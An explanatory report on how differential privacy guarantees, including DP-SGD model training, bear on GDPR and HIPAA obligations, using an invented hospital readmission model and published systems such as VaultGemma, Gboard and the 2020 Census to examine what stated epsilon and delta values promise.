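# Differential privacy and legal compliance: what the guarantee settles under the GDPR and HIPAA, and what it leaves open

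## Differential privacy, the GDPR and HIPAA in brief

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. The output may be a statistic, a table or a trained machine-learning model. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and Microsoft have since used it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the risk to people's privacy when their information appears in a dataset. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on personal data. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the 1996 US statute under which federal rules protect medical information. An organisation that uses differential privacy to train a model on patient records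 will want to know which of its duties under these laws it has met by doing so.

Differential privacy grew out of repeated failures to anonymise data. Organisations used to remove the names from a dataset, publish the rest and call it anonymous. Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2017) recount two cases in *Differential Privacy*, a primer for lawyers and social scientists. Latanya Sweeney took supposedly anonymous insurance data on Massachusetts patients and matched it to the Cambridge voter roll, using the birth date, sex and zip code that appeared in both. Many patients had a combination that nobody else shared, so the match revealed their names. In 2006 AOL published the search histories of 650,000 users, and the New York Times soon identified one of them. AOL withdrew the files, but copies stayed online. Both publishers had in effect misjudged what outsiders would know or could find out.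 A differential privacy guarantee doesn't depend on such a judgement, because it holds whatever else an attacker knows.

### The definition

Nissim and colleagues explain the guarantee through the example of John, who fills in a questionnaire for a study of income and health. He worries that the results might reveal his HIV status and raise his life insurance premium. If the researchers ran the same analysis without his answers, the result could disclose nothing specific to him. Differential privacy requires the result computed with his answers to be hard to tell apart from the result computed without them. Only a computation that involves chance can meet this requirement. A program that always returned the same figure from the same data would usually return slightly different figures with and without John's answers, and anyone who knew the other participants' answers could work out the difference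 his answers made.

Formally, let A be a randomised computation (the literature calls it a mechanism), let D be a dataset, and let D′ be the same dataset with one unit of data added or removed. A is (epsilon, delta)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The left side is the probability that the output lands in S when the unit is present; Pr(A(D′) ∈ S) is the probability when it is absent. Epsilon (ε) sets how far the two may differ. The number e is about 2.718, so an epsilon of 0.1 allows a factor of 1.11 and an epsilon of 1 a factor of 2.72. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, which Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, gloss as the probability that the guarantee may be broken. With delta at zero the guarantee is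 "pure". The formula leaves open what a unit is. It may be one record or everything a dataset holds about one person, and whoever states an epsilon has to state this unit of privacy with it.

Randomised response, an old survey technique for embarrassing questions, shows the definition at work. A researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever been treated for depression. Each of them privately flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore gives a yes with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no gives a yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, and it is 3 for the answer no as well. So the scheme satisfies the definition with e^ε = 3, which makes epsilon about 1.1, and with delta at zero. (The comparison here is between two possible answers from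 the same person. The formula above compares a unit's presence with its absence. Both versions are in use, and an epsilon under one is not quite the same promise as an epsilon under the other.)

The researcher can still estimate the share of the group that has had treatment. If that share is p, she should expect a share of 1/4 + p/2 to answer yes. If 400 of the 1,000 answer yes, p is about 30%, give or take 3 percentage points because of the randomness of the coin flips. She also learns a limited amount about each respondent. If she put the chance that a given person had been treated at 30% before the survey, she should put it at 56% after that person answers yes, which multiplies the odds by exactly 3.

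Most uses of differential privacy add noise to a result and leave the individual answers unchanged. The amount of noise depends on the result's sensitivity, which is the most the result can change when one unit changes. A count of readmitted patients, with one record per patient, has a sensitivity of 1. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe the Laplace mechanism as adding random noise whose scale is the sensitivity divided by epsilon. With epsilon at 0.5, the scale is 2, and the published count falls within 6 of the true one about 95 times in 100. The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from the bell curve and needs a delta above zero. At the same epsilon and a delta of 10^-7, the textbook formula gives a standard deviation of about 11. Errors of this size are negligible in a count of 30,000 but could exceed a count of 4. This is intended, because small counts are the ones that expose people.

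### Composition and post-processing

Privacy losses add up across releases, a property called composition. If an organisation makes one release with (ε₁, δ₁) and another from the same data with (ε₂, δ₂), the two together satisfy differential privacy with (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). A hospital that publishes one statistic at epsilon 1 every month reaches a total epsilon of 12 by the end of the year, if every release uses the same records. More refined calculations often give a smaller total, especially over many small releases, but the total still grows. Decades earlier, database researchers had described the underlying problem in terms of a "tracker", an attacker who combines the results of several harmless-looking queries to work out a confidential entry. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal trace the practice of judging every new query in light of earlier ones to this attack. Organisations that use differential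 privacy therefore set a privacy budget, the total epsilon and delta they will allow across all releases from the same data.

Nothing done to a differentially private output can weaken its guarantee, provided no one goes back to the data. This rule, called post-processing, covers rounding the output, compressing it, querying a model a million times and comparing its answers with a voter roll. It holds because, for any function applied to the output, the event that the result falls in some set T is the same as the event that the original output falls in some set S, and the definition already holds for every S. An engineer who fine-tunes a differentially private model on the original records has gone back to the data, so the old epsilon no longer applies to the resulting model.

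### How DP-SGD trains a model

Models are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent. The program draws a small batch of records and computes a gradient for each one, which describes how to shift the model's parameters, and how far, to reduce its error on that record. It shifts the parameters according to the average gradient, then repeats the process thousands of times. A very unusual record can produce a very large gradient and have a distinct effect on the model. DP-SGD, the standard way to train with differential privacy, changes the step to prevent this.

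With a training set of a million records, the program might begin each step by putting each record into the batch independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A batch then holds about 1,000 records, and most steps don't use any given record. The program computes each sampled record's gradient separately and clips it, shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C without changing its direction. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.4 stays the same. Adding or removing one record can then change the sum of the gradients by at most C, so the sum has a known sensitivity. The program adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to C to every coordinate of the sum. It then divides the noisy sum by 1,000, scales it by the learning rate, and uses the result to update the parameters.

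At the end of the step, software called a privacy accountant records the step's privacy loss. Adding more noise reduces this loss, and so does lowering the sampling rate, because each record is then less likely to be in the batch. The accountant combines the losses from all the steps into one epsilon for a chosen delta, and training has to stop before that epsilon exceeds the privacy budget.

The training program reads raw records at every step and holds their exact gradients in memory before it clips them, sums them and adds noise. The guarantee applies from the noisy sums onward. Anything computed from those sums alone is post-processing, so the guarantee also covers the final weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and every intermediate version of them. It does not cover the training machine, its temporary files or access by staff who can log in to it.

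### Central and local forms

Used this way, DP-SGD is an example of central differential privacy, in which a trusted party holds everyone's raw data and adds randomness to what it releases. In the local form, each person's data is randomised before the collector receives it, as in the depression survey, so the collector never holds a true answer that it could leak. Google's RAPPOR, which gathers usage statistics from the Chrome browser, was the first widespread use of the local form, according to Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal. The first deployment of any kind, the Census Bureau's map of American commuting patterns, used the central form. The bureau had the underlying records and protected what it published.

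The local form is much less accurate. A trusted party with the true answers of those 1,000 respondents could publish the number of yeses, at the same epsilon of 1.1, with a typical error of 1.3 people, compared with about 27 for randomised response. With a million respondents, the central error would still be 1.3, but the local error would be about 870. Hospital projects are nearly always central because clinicians need true records to treat patients, so the hospital holds them whether or not anyone trains a model. The guarantee does not make those stored records any less sensitive.

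### The GDPR

The GDPR became enforceable in May 2018, replacing a 1995 directive. *CHAPTER I*, the copy of the opening articles from Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), defines the regulation's main terms. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if others can pick them out, directly or indirectly, by a name, a number, a location or a combination of physical, genetic, economic or social traits. The chapter separately defines "data concerning health" as information about a person's health, including the care they have received. Processing covers almost anything one can do to personal data, including collecting, storing, altering, consulting, using, disclosing or erasing it. Training a model on patient records is therefore processing, regardless of how much noise is added to the gradients.

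Under the GDPR, a controller decides, alone or with others, why and how personal data is processed, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. Replacing names with codes and storing the key separately and securely is pseudonymisation, and a controller who keeps the key still holds personal data. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, which is information that does not relate to anyone identifiable by means reasonably likely to be used.

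In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to amend the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information would not always count as personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual. The member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing wording, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so final negotiations could not begin, and the 2016 definition still applied.

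The regulation has a long reach. It covers processing in the context of an establishment in the Union, wherever the computers stand, and also covers organisations outside the Union that offer goods or services to people in it or monitor their behaviour there. Article 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), as the law is formally titled, lays down the principles that bind a controller:

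- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller has a legal ground for the processing, treats people fairly and is open with them about it.
- Purpose limitation: it collects data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and does not reuse it for incompatible ones. Research and statistics, with safeguards, do not count as incompatible.
- Data minimisation: it uses data that is adequate, relevant and no more than the purpose requires.
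- Accuracy: it keeps data correct and, where necessary, current, and promptly erases or corrects what is wrong.
- Storage limitation: it keeps data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires, with longer periods for archives, research and statistics.
- Integrity and confidentiality: it secures data against unauthorised or unlawful processing, loss and damage.
- Accountability: it is responsible for all of this and able to demonstrate it.

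The GDPR gives individuals rights and organisations duties based on these principles. The rights listed in the EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, include a person's right to see their data and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. The duties include assessing the impact of high-risk processing in advance.

### HIPAA

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR. Its privacy statutes cover particular sectors, and HIPAA's rules bind particular organisations in health care. The de-identification guidance from HHS, the US Department of Health and Human Services, lists three kinds of covered entity: health plans, health care clearinghouses (which convert billing data between formats), and health care providers that carry out certain standard transactions electronically. A business associate is an outside person or firm whose work or services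 for a covered entity involve using or disclosing protected health information. HIPAA can therefore cover a diagnosis in a hospital's files but not the same diagnosis in a fitness app that the patient chose for herself, whereas the GDPR would cover both.

Protected health information (PHI) is information about a person's health, care or payment for care that a covered entity or business associate holds or transmits, and that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. This definition can exclude statistics computed from individual records. HHS says that a hospital bill is PHI, but a health plan's report that its members are 45 years old on average is not, because nobody could reasonably use the average to identify a member.

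The two most relevant sets of regulations under HIPAA are the Privacy Rule and the Security Rule. The Privacy Rule permits only the uses and disclosures of PHI that it provides for or that the individual authorises. The Security Rule requires administrative, physical and technical safeguards for electronic PHI, such as risk analysis, server-room access controls and limits on who can open a file. Health information that meets the Privacy Rule's Safe Harbor or Expert Determination standard counts as de-identified. It is then no longer PHI, and the Privacy Rule does not restrict its use or disclosure.

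### An output guarantee and two laws about handling

A differential privacy guarantee describes the output of one mechanism, whereas the GDPR and HIPAA govern the handling of data from collection to deletion. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes the GDPR as a data governance framework that pushes companies to plan how they collect, use and destroy data. It also stresses the GDPR's presumption that using personal data is illegal without a sound basis. HIPAA is narrower, but its Privacy Rule starts from a similar presumption about protected health information (PHI).

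A project can therefore satisfy differential privacy and still break the law. A clinic might gather records with no legal ground, leave them on an unprotected server, ignore patients who ask to see them, and train a model on them with an epsilon of 0.1. The guarantee would be valid and very strong, but the clinic would have breached two of the Article 5 principles, lawfulness and security, as well as its patients' right to see the data it holds on them. Neither law requires differential privacy by name, so an organisation with a proper legal ground, tight security and good records may be able to comply without it when training a model for its own use.

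Differential privacy is relevant to both laws because it limits what an output can reveal about a person. If a set of weights is anonymous under the GDPR, or de-identified under HIPAA, whoever receives it is free of most of the duties that attach to patient data. But Nissim and colleagues insist that privacy in their sense is a property of the computation and cannot be judged from a particular output. Two training runs, one with noise and one without, could in principle produce identical weights, and only the first would carry a guarantee. The legal definitions apply to the information itself. The test under the GDPR is whether it relates to an identifiable person, and under HIPAA whether there is a reasonable basis for identifying anyone from it. Showing that the weights meet either standard therefore takes an argument beyond the value of epsilon. Even if the weights count as anonymous in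 a recipient's hands, the records used to train them were personal data throughout the training, and the controller owed every duty in Article 5 of the GDPR while it used them.

### The hospital case

In an invented example, a hospital group with sites in the EU and the US holds 1,000,000 admission records from 200,000 patients. It uses DP-SGD in the central form to train a model that predicts a patient's risk of readmission, and states a guarantee of epsilon = 2 and delta = 10^-7 per admission record. The group wants to give the model's weights to a software vendor.

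The unit of privacy is one admission. Adding or removing one admission changes the probability of any set of outcomes by at most a factor of e^2, about 7.4, plus one in ten million. Patients have five admissions on average, so removing an average patient removes five units, and these figures do not directly apply to that change.

Under the GDPR, the records are data concerning health, the training is processing, and the group is the controller, or its member companies are joint controllers if they decide together. If an EU site runs the project as part of its own activities, the GDPR also covers the American patients' records, because its scope does not depend on where a patient lives. Under HIPAA, the US sites are covered entities, assuming they bill electronically as hospitals ordinarily do, and the records they hold are PHI. Both laws can therefore apply to part of the pooled dataset.

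The vendor's position is less settled and depends on whether the weights still count as personal data or PHI. If they do, the group needs a lawful way to disclose them, and the vendor has its own duties. It takes these on as a processor or business associate if it works on the group's behalf, and possibly as a controller under the GDPR if it uses the model for its own purposes. If the weights are anonymous and de-identified, neither law restricts the vendor's use of them, so it can build them into a product and sell it.

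## What a stated epsilon and delta promise

The hospital group states its guarantee as epsilon = 2 and delta = 10^-7 per admission record. A privacy officer can use this statement to calculate how far the guarantee limits an attacker, and how much that limit weakens for a patient with several admissions or after another year of training. She also needs some facts that the statement omits.

### What a privacy claim has to state

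*We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of what a privacy label for differential privacy should contain, lists nine categories of information that experts considered essential. They include the privacy parameters, the unit of privacy, the mechanism and the deployment model. Someone who has to draw a legal conclusion needs at least the following:

- Epsilon, and the version of differential privacy it belongs to. Some organisations report their budgets in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), whose parameter, rho, is on a different scale.
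- Delta. A program that published each record in full with a probability of 10^-7 would satisfy the definition at that delta, so delta should be far below one divided by the number of records. With a million records, the hospital group's delta allows 0.1 such disclosures on average. The choice of delta also moves epsilon. The same Gaussian mechanism can have an epsilon of 2.0 at a delta of 10^-7 and about 1.6 at 10^-5. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, point out that a publisher can therefore pick the delta that makes epsilon look small.
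- The unit of privacy, which may be a record, a document, a device or a person.
- The releases covered. Earlier versions of the model and statistics from the same records use up privacy too. So do trial models, if engineers compared them to choose the final settings.
- Who is trusted with the raw data, which differs between the central and the local form.
- Whether the guarantee covers pretraining data, if the model started from one that somebody had already trained.

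The hospital group has stated epsilon, delta and the privacy unit, but not whether other releases share the budget, who could see the raw records, or whether it started from a pretrained model. These questions are partly matters of judgement. In *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024) argue that applying differential privacy well requires answering some of the messy privacy questions it was supposed to make unnecessary. Their examples involve cases where the mathematics requires strict control over which datasets count as neighbours and how much privacy loss has accumulated.

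### The limit on an attacker's belief

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain admission, to a psychiatric ward for instance, was in the training data. Before she sees the weights, she puts the probability at p. Seeing them multiplies her odds by the ratio between the probability of getting those weights with the record and the probability of getting them without it. If delta is zero, this ratio is at most e^ε, so the most she can come to believe is

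largest posterior = e^ε p / (1 − p + e^ε p)

With p at 1%, her odds start at 1 to 99. An epsilon of 2 can raise them to 7.4 to 99, a probability of 6.9%.

The same limit applies to membership inference, in which an attacker runs a test that flags records as members of the training set. The true positive rate is the share of real members it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags by mistake. As Terada and colleagues set out, every such test obeys

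true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

A companion bound, 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false positive rate − δ), keeps the limit on the true positive rate below 100% when epsilon is large. At a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate can be at most 7.4% under the hospital group's claim. If the attacker tested 1,000 admissions from the training set and 99,000 others, she could expect to flag at most 74 members and 990 non-members. About 7% of her flags would then be right, which matches the calculation from a 1% prior.

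| Epsilon (delta = 0) | Largest belief, starting from 1% | Largest belief, starting from 50% | Largest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88.1% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.995% | 99.996% |

Epsilon is an exponent, so the step from 2 to 8 turns a real limit into almost none.

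These figures concern whether a record is present. An attacker who already knows that it is present may want to learn which of two diagnoses it contains. Replacing one version of the record with the other takes one removal and one addition, so the factor is e^(2ε), and at epsilon 2 a belief of 1% could rise to 36%. The formula also doesn't limit what someone can learn from the model about patients in general. If the weights show that people with heart failure often return within a month, an insurer may think worse of anyone with heart failure, including people who have never visited these hospitals.

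### From one admission to one patient

Most patients care whether an outsider can tell that they were a patient at all, and it matters little to them which admission revealed it. So a guarantee for a single admission has to be converted to one that covers all five of an average patient's admissions.

The standard conversion removes the admissions one at a time. Each removal allows a factor of e^2, so five allow e^10. The deltas grow faster than fivefold, because every later factor also multiplies the deltas that have already accumulated. For k records,

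ε for the group = kε

δ for the group = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With k = 5, epsilon is 10 and delta is 10^-7 × 3,447, or about 3.4 × 10^-4.

An epsilon of 10 allows a factor of about 22,000, so an attacker who began at 1% could end at 99.6%, as the table shows. The converted delta is also much too large for a population of this size. If all 200,000 patients had five admissions, it would permit a process that disclosed the complete records of 69 of them on average. DP-SGD doesn't fail in that way, because Gaussian noise makes every set of weights possible whether or not the patient is in the training data. But a reader can't deduce this from epsilon and delta alone, as Terada and colleagues note of any single pair with a delta above zero.

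The conversion soon breaks down for patients with more admissions. At nine admissions, the formula gives a delta above 1, and a guarantee with a delta of 1 or more places no limit on what can be disclosed. People admitted nine times tend to be seriously or chronically ill, so the guarantee is weakest for the patients with the most sensitive records.

Multiplying epsilon by k is somewhat pessimistic. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) derive the exact limit for k copies of a record when delta is zero, and prove that it is always lower than this simple conversion suggests. For five copies at epsilon 2, the difference is too small to help, because the largest possible gap between the true and false positive rates falls only from 99.99 to 99.6 percentage points.

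A better remedy is to make the patient the unit of privacy. The training program would sample patients instead of admissions, add up the gradients from all of a patient's admissions, and clip the total. A stated epsilon of 2 would then apply to every patient, whether they had one admission or thirty. The model would be less accurate, because the program would have 200,000 units instead of a million and the same noise would have a larger effect. Lowering the epsilon per record to 0.4 works less well, because it gives a patient with five admissions an epsilon of 2 but one with twenty an epsilon of 8.

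### What yearly retraining adds

The hospital group will probably want to retrain its model every year on both old and new records. Epsilons and deltas add up across runs, so an admission included in five runs has a total epsilon of 10 and a delta of 5 × 10^-7. A patient whose five admissions were all included from the first run reaches a delta of about 0.0017 and an epsilon of 50, which makes the factor e^50 a 22-digit number. A patient first admitted in the fifth year still has an epsilon of 2, so the same model gives different patients different guarantees.

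But plain addition overstates the loss. Terada and colleagues give the exact rule for Gaussian noise, under which the combined privacy loss is the square root of the sum of the squared losses, so five equal releases count as √5, or about 2.2, times one release. If each year's training behaved like a single Gaussian mechanism, five years would bring the epsilon per admission to about 4.8 at a delta of 10^-7, instead of 10. Real DP-SGD runs consist of thousands of noisy steps on random batches, so the group has to apply the privacy accountant to all the runs together, which it can do only if it has kept the settings of every run.

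The group could also fix a total epsilon in advance and divide it among the runs. If the epsilons simply add, a total of 2 per admission over five years allows 0.4 for each yearly run. Or the group could update last year's model using only new admissions. Each admission would then enter one run and keep its epsilon of 2, but a patient who returned every year would still accumulate privacy loss.

### Pretraining data

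Many models start from a general one that another developer has trained. If the hospital group took a language model trained on web text and fine-tuned it on doctors' notes with DP-SGD, the stated epsilon would cover only the notes. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, warn that such a model may have memorised personal details during pretraining, that private fine-tuning doesn't erase them, and that the label "private" can create a false sense of security. Web pages can contain someone's phone number or diagnosis, even though developers often call web data public.

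The guarantee from private pretraining does not cover data added in later fine-tuning. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, with differential privacy from the first step. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned it and three other small models on 75,000 ordinary examples mixed with 800 email addresses and phone numbers. Some of these appeared once and others up to 50 times. The researchers then gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the model produced that address or number. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma reproduced 45.8% of the items it had seen 50 times.

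### Guarantees in published systems

Sinha and colleagues state VaultGemma's guarantee as an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10^-10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words). The epsilon matches the hospital group's, but the unit protected is a stretch of text. The training program packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. It could also draw the same document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit. By the group formula, a text that fitted into one sequence and appeared seven times has an epsilon of 14 and a delta of about 2 × 10^-5. A person mentioned on hundreds of web pages has no meaningful guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and which Google had built earlier without differential privacy. Even this level of protection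 reduced performance considerably, and on standard benchmarks VaultGemma does about as well as non-private models from roughly five years before.

Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, trains its language models on what people type and uses a privacy unit much closer to a person. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) count the privacy budget over every training round in which a device takes part. Their new English model has a zCDP rho of 0.215, against 0.641 for its predecessor, and users typed as fast with it as before. These values correspond to epsilons of about 4.3 and 7.8 at a delta of 10^-10, by the tightest conversion formula that Terada and colleagues discuss. Rho therefore fell threefold, which Google describes as a threefold reduction in the budget, but epsilon fell by less than half. The improvement came largely from scheduling.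 The new system collects encrypted data from devices before training begins, so it can spread out each device's contributions. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, no device took part more than three times under the new system, while the old one allowed up to eight.

Gboard also shows that who users have to trust can change while the mechanism stays central. In the old system, phones computed gradients and uploaded them, and users could not check what Google's servers did next. Phones now upload the training data itself in encrypted form. Only programs listed in a public log can decrypt it, inside protected areas of the server's processors, and outsiders can read those programs to check the guarantee. But users have to trust the processors, which Daly and colleagues acknowledge have known weaknesses. So far Google has used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth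 of VaultGemma's size.

Noor and colleagues fine-tuned their language models, which are among the newest private ones, using DP-SGD with an epsilon of 5 and a delta of 10^-5 per training example. The US Census Bureau reported a larger epsilon of 19.61, at a smaller delta of 10^-10, for the 2020 figures that states use to draw electoral districts.

| System | Stated guarantee | Unit of privacy |
|---|---|---|
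| VaultGemma (2025) | epsilon 2.0, delta 1.1 × 10^-10 | a sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Gboard English model (2026) | zCDP rho 0.215 (epsilon about 4.3 at delta 10^-10) | a device, over all of training |
| Research models of Noor and colleagues (2026) | epsilon 5, delta 10^-5 | a training example |
| 2020 US Census redistricting data | epsilon 19.61, delta 10^-10 | a person or housing unit |
| Hospital group (invented) | epsilon 2, delta 10^-7 | an admission |

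Ranking these systems by epsilon would be a mistake because their epsilons cover different amounts of data. Gboard's epsilon of 4.3 covers everything a phone contributed, which for most people is a stronger guarantee than an epsilon of 2 for each 1,024 tokens of their writing.

### The dispute over large epsilons

In 2021 Josep Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argued that developers were still claiming differential privacy while using epsilons so large that the guarantee had lost its meaning. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) describes the choice of epsilon in practice as seemingly arbitrary, and raises the concern that the label implies a theoretical guarantee that large epsilons have removed. It also questions whether any epsilon other than zero has a clear interpretation. I think small values do, since at epsilon 0.1 a belief of 1% can rise only to 1.1%. The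 criticism is right about large values, however. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, note that deep-learning developers commonly accept any epsilon below 10, and that an epsilon of about 10 can in theory let an attacker infer a personal attribute with more than 99% accuracy.

The usual reply is that real attacks do not achieve this. Sinha and colleagues prompted VaultGemma with excerpts from about a million training samples and detected no memorised text, whereas every earlier, non-private Gemma model had memorised some. Noor and colleagues made 9,600 attempts to extract an address or number from their private models. All failed, even for items that had appeared 50 times, for which the group formula gives an epsilon of 250. When one of the four models was trained without DP-SGD,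 attacks extracted 88% of the items that had appeared just ten times.

Part of the explanation is that a single pair of epsilon and delta values summarizes a mechanism poorly. Terada and colleagues started from the Census Bureau's original zCDP guarantee and calculated the pure epsilon, with delta at zero, that would limit an attacker equally at a given false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, it was 4.25, compared with the published epsilon of 19.61. This means the best possible attack finds at most 70% of its targets, whereas the published pair allows nearly all of them to be found. That is an improvement, but the protection is still not strong. At a false positive rate of 5%, the equivalent epsilon of 2.94 still allows an attacker to find about 95%.

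The hospital group's figures also improve if we again suppose that its training behaved like one Gaussian mechanism. At a false positive rate of 1%, the converted pair would allow a true positive rate of almost 100% for a patient with five admissions, while the exact curve for the Gaussian mechanism allows 39%. For a single admission, the limit falls from 7.4% to 2.8%.

The protection also depends on what the attacker wants to learn. Kulynych and colleagues prove one bound for three kinds of attack: singling out a record, inferring an attribute, and reconstructing data. They assume an attacker who knows every record except the target's. Her chance of success with the model is at most the true positive rate of the best membership test whose false positive rate equals her chance of success without the model. Secrets that are hard to guess therefore stay fairly safe at values of epsilon that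 give no protection against a yes-or-no question. Che and colleagues find that, with delta at zero, keeping the success of a single guess below 1% requires a secret drawn evenly from at least 739 possibilities at epsilon 2, and from 2.2 million at epsilon 10. A phone number with seven unknown digits meets both thresholds, while a diagnosis from a list of 1,000 equally likely ones meets only the threshold for epsilon 2.

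Kulynych and colleagues apply their bound to the Census Bureau's state-level data, which has an epsilon of 10.6. Under their bound, an attacker's largest possible gain over the baseline is 52 percentage points, compared with more than 99 under a standard analysis. When they assume that the attacker is trying to infer a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the gain almost vanishes. But someone who always guessed "no disease" would already be right in 99.99% of cases, which leaves almost no room for improvement on average, and we can learn little from the average about the few who are ill. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a publisher could make a release look safer by choosing a convenient baseline.

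An attack's average accuracy can similarly hide its success against a few people. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, cite a well-known attack on anonymised Netflix ratings that identified 2 of 50 targets with high confidence, though its accuracy over all 50 might have looked harmless. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that an attack may fail because it was weak. Noor and colleagues tested models of one to two billion parameters with at most ten random samples per item, and they say that stronger prompting could reveal more. Some of their private models had also learned too little to leak much. The private version of VaultGemma scored 32% on a task with three possible answers, no better than guessing. No known bound explains why the items that appeared 50 times were safe,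 so those experiments are the only evidence of their safety.

Models with large epsilons often resist every attack anyone has tried, but the epsilon itself proves very little of that resistance. The privacy officer can learn more by asking the hospital group for the privacy accountant's full curve of true against false positive rates, calculated per patient and including every planned retraining. If the group can supply only "epsilon 2 per admission", she should treat the claim as an epsilon of 10 for the average patient and as no guarantee for anyone with nine or more admissions.

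## Whether the data may be used: purpose limitation and permitted uses

A privacy officer who accepts the hospital group's epsilon still has to find out whether the group may use the records for this model. Epsilon can't settle that, because the definition of differential privacy has no term for who uses the output or why. Under the post-processing rule, the same epsilon and delta hold whatever someone does with the model's weights, as long as they don't go back to the training records. A discharge nurse might combine the weights with new patients' charts to list people to phone next week, while an insurer might combine them with an application form to set a premium. The same proof covers both uses, as well as any use by people to whom the nurse or insurer passes the model.

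The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, by contrast, restricts the choice of f. The principle has constitutional status in the EU. Hoofnagle and colleagues quote Article 8 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires any processing of personal data to have specified purposes and a legitimate basis.

### A legal basis, and a second condition for health data

Article 6(1) of the GDPR lists six legal bases: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. A public hospital would normally rely on its public task, because public authorities cannot use legitimate interests for their official work. A private hospital might rely on legitimate interests, and differential privacy can help it do so.

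In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explained how legitimate interests can justify using personal data for AI models. The controller must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that the interests of the people concerned don't override it. The EDPB (2024) accepts that technical safeguards can support the claim of necessity even when they don't make a model anonymous. Differential privacy also reduces some of the risks that the EDPB lists for the final balance, namely attacks that reveal what was in the training data, such as membership inference and extraction.

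But the same balance includes people's interest in controlling their data and what they could reasonably expect when they handed it over. A patient who thought only her doctors would use her records has the same objection whether epsilon is 0.1 or 10.

Health data needs a second permission, because Article 9 prohibits processing it unless one of a closed list of exceptions applies. Those relevant to a hospital are explicit consent, the provision of care or the management of health services, public health, and scientific research. Apart from consent, these generally need support in EU or national law, although a contract with a health professional can also support the exception for care. Strong protection of the data is not itself an exception. The hospital group could plausibly use the exception for care or health service management for a model that plans follow-up for its own patients, but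 that exception fits a model built for a vendor to sell much less well.

Member states may also add their own conditions for health data, so two EU sites could need different permissions for the same training run. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, also applies the double requirement outside hospitals, to developers who train models on health information collected from the web.

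### New purposes and the compatibility test

Hospitals write admission records in order to treat people and to bill for it. Training a model is usually a later idea. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, make this observation about shops, which rarely collect customer data in order to train models and often want to reuse what they already hold. Unless the person consents to the new purpose or a suitable law provides for it, Article 6(4) requires the controller to ask whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. It names five factors to consider:

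- the link between the two purposes
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the people and the controller
- the nature of the data, including whether it concerns health
- the possible consequences for the people concerned
- the existence of appropriate safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation

Differential privacy counts under the safeguards factor. It also improves the assessment of consequences, but only for one kind of consequence, the exposure of someone's record through the model. It does not change the other three factors.

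In the hospital group example, the test leads to very different results for the nurse and the insurer. Follow-up calls are closely linked to the original treatment, come from the same institution, and at worst annoy patients. Insurance pricing has little to do with treatment, can cost patients money, and uses what they told their doctors in confidence. The safeguard is the same in both cases. It might decide a close case, such as whether the group may use the model to plan staffing across its sites, but pricing is not close enough for the safeguard to change the result.

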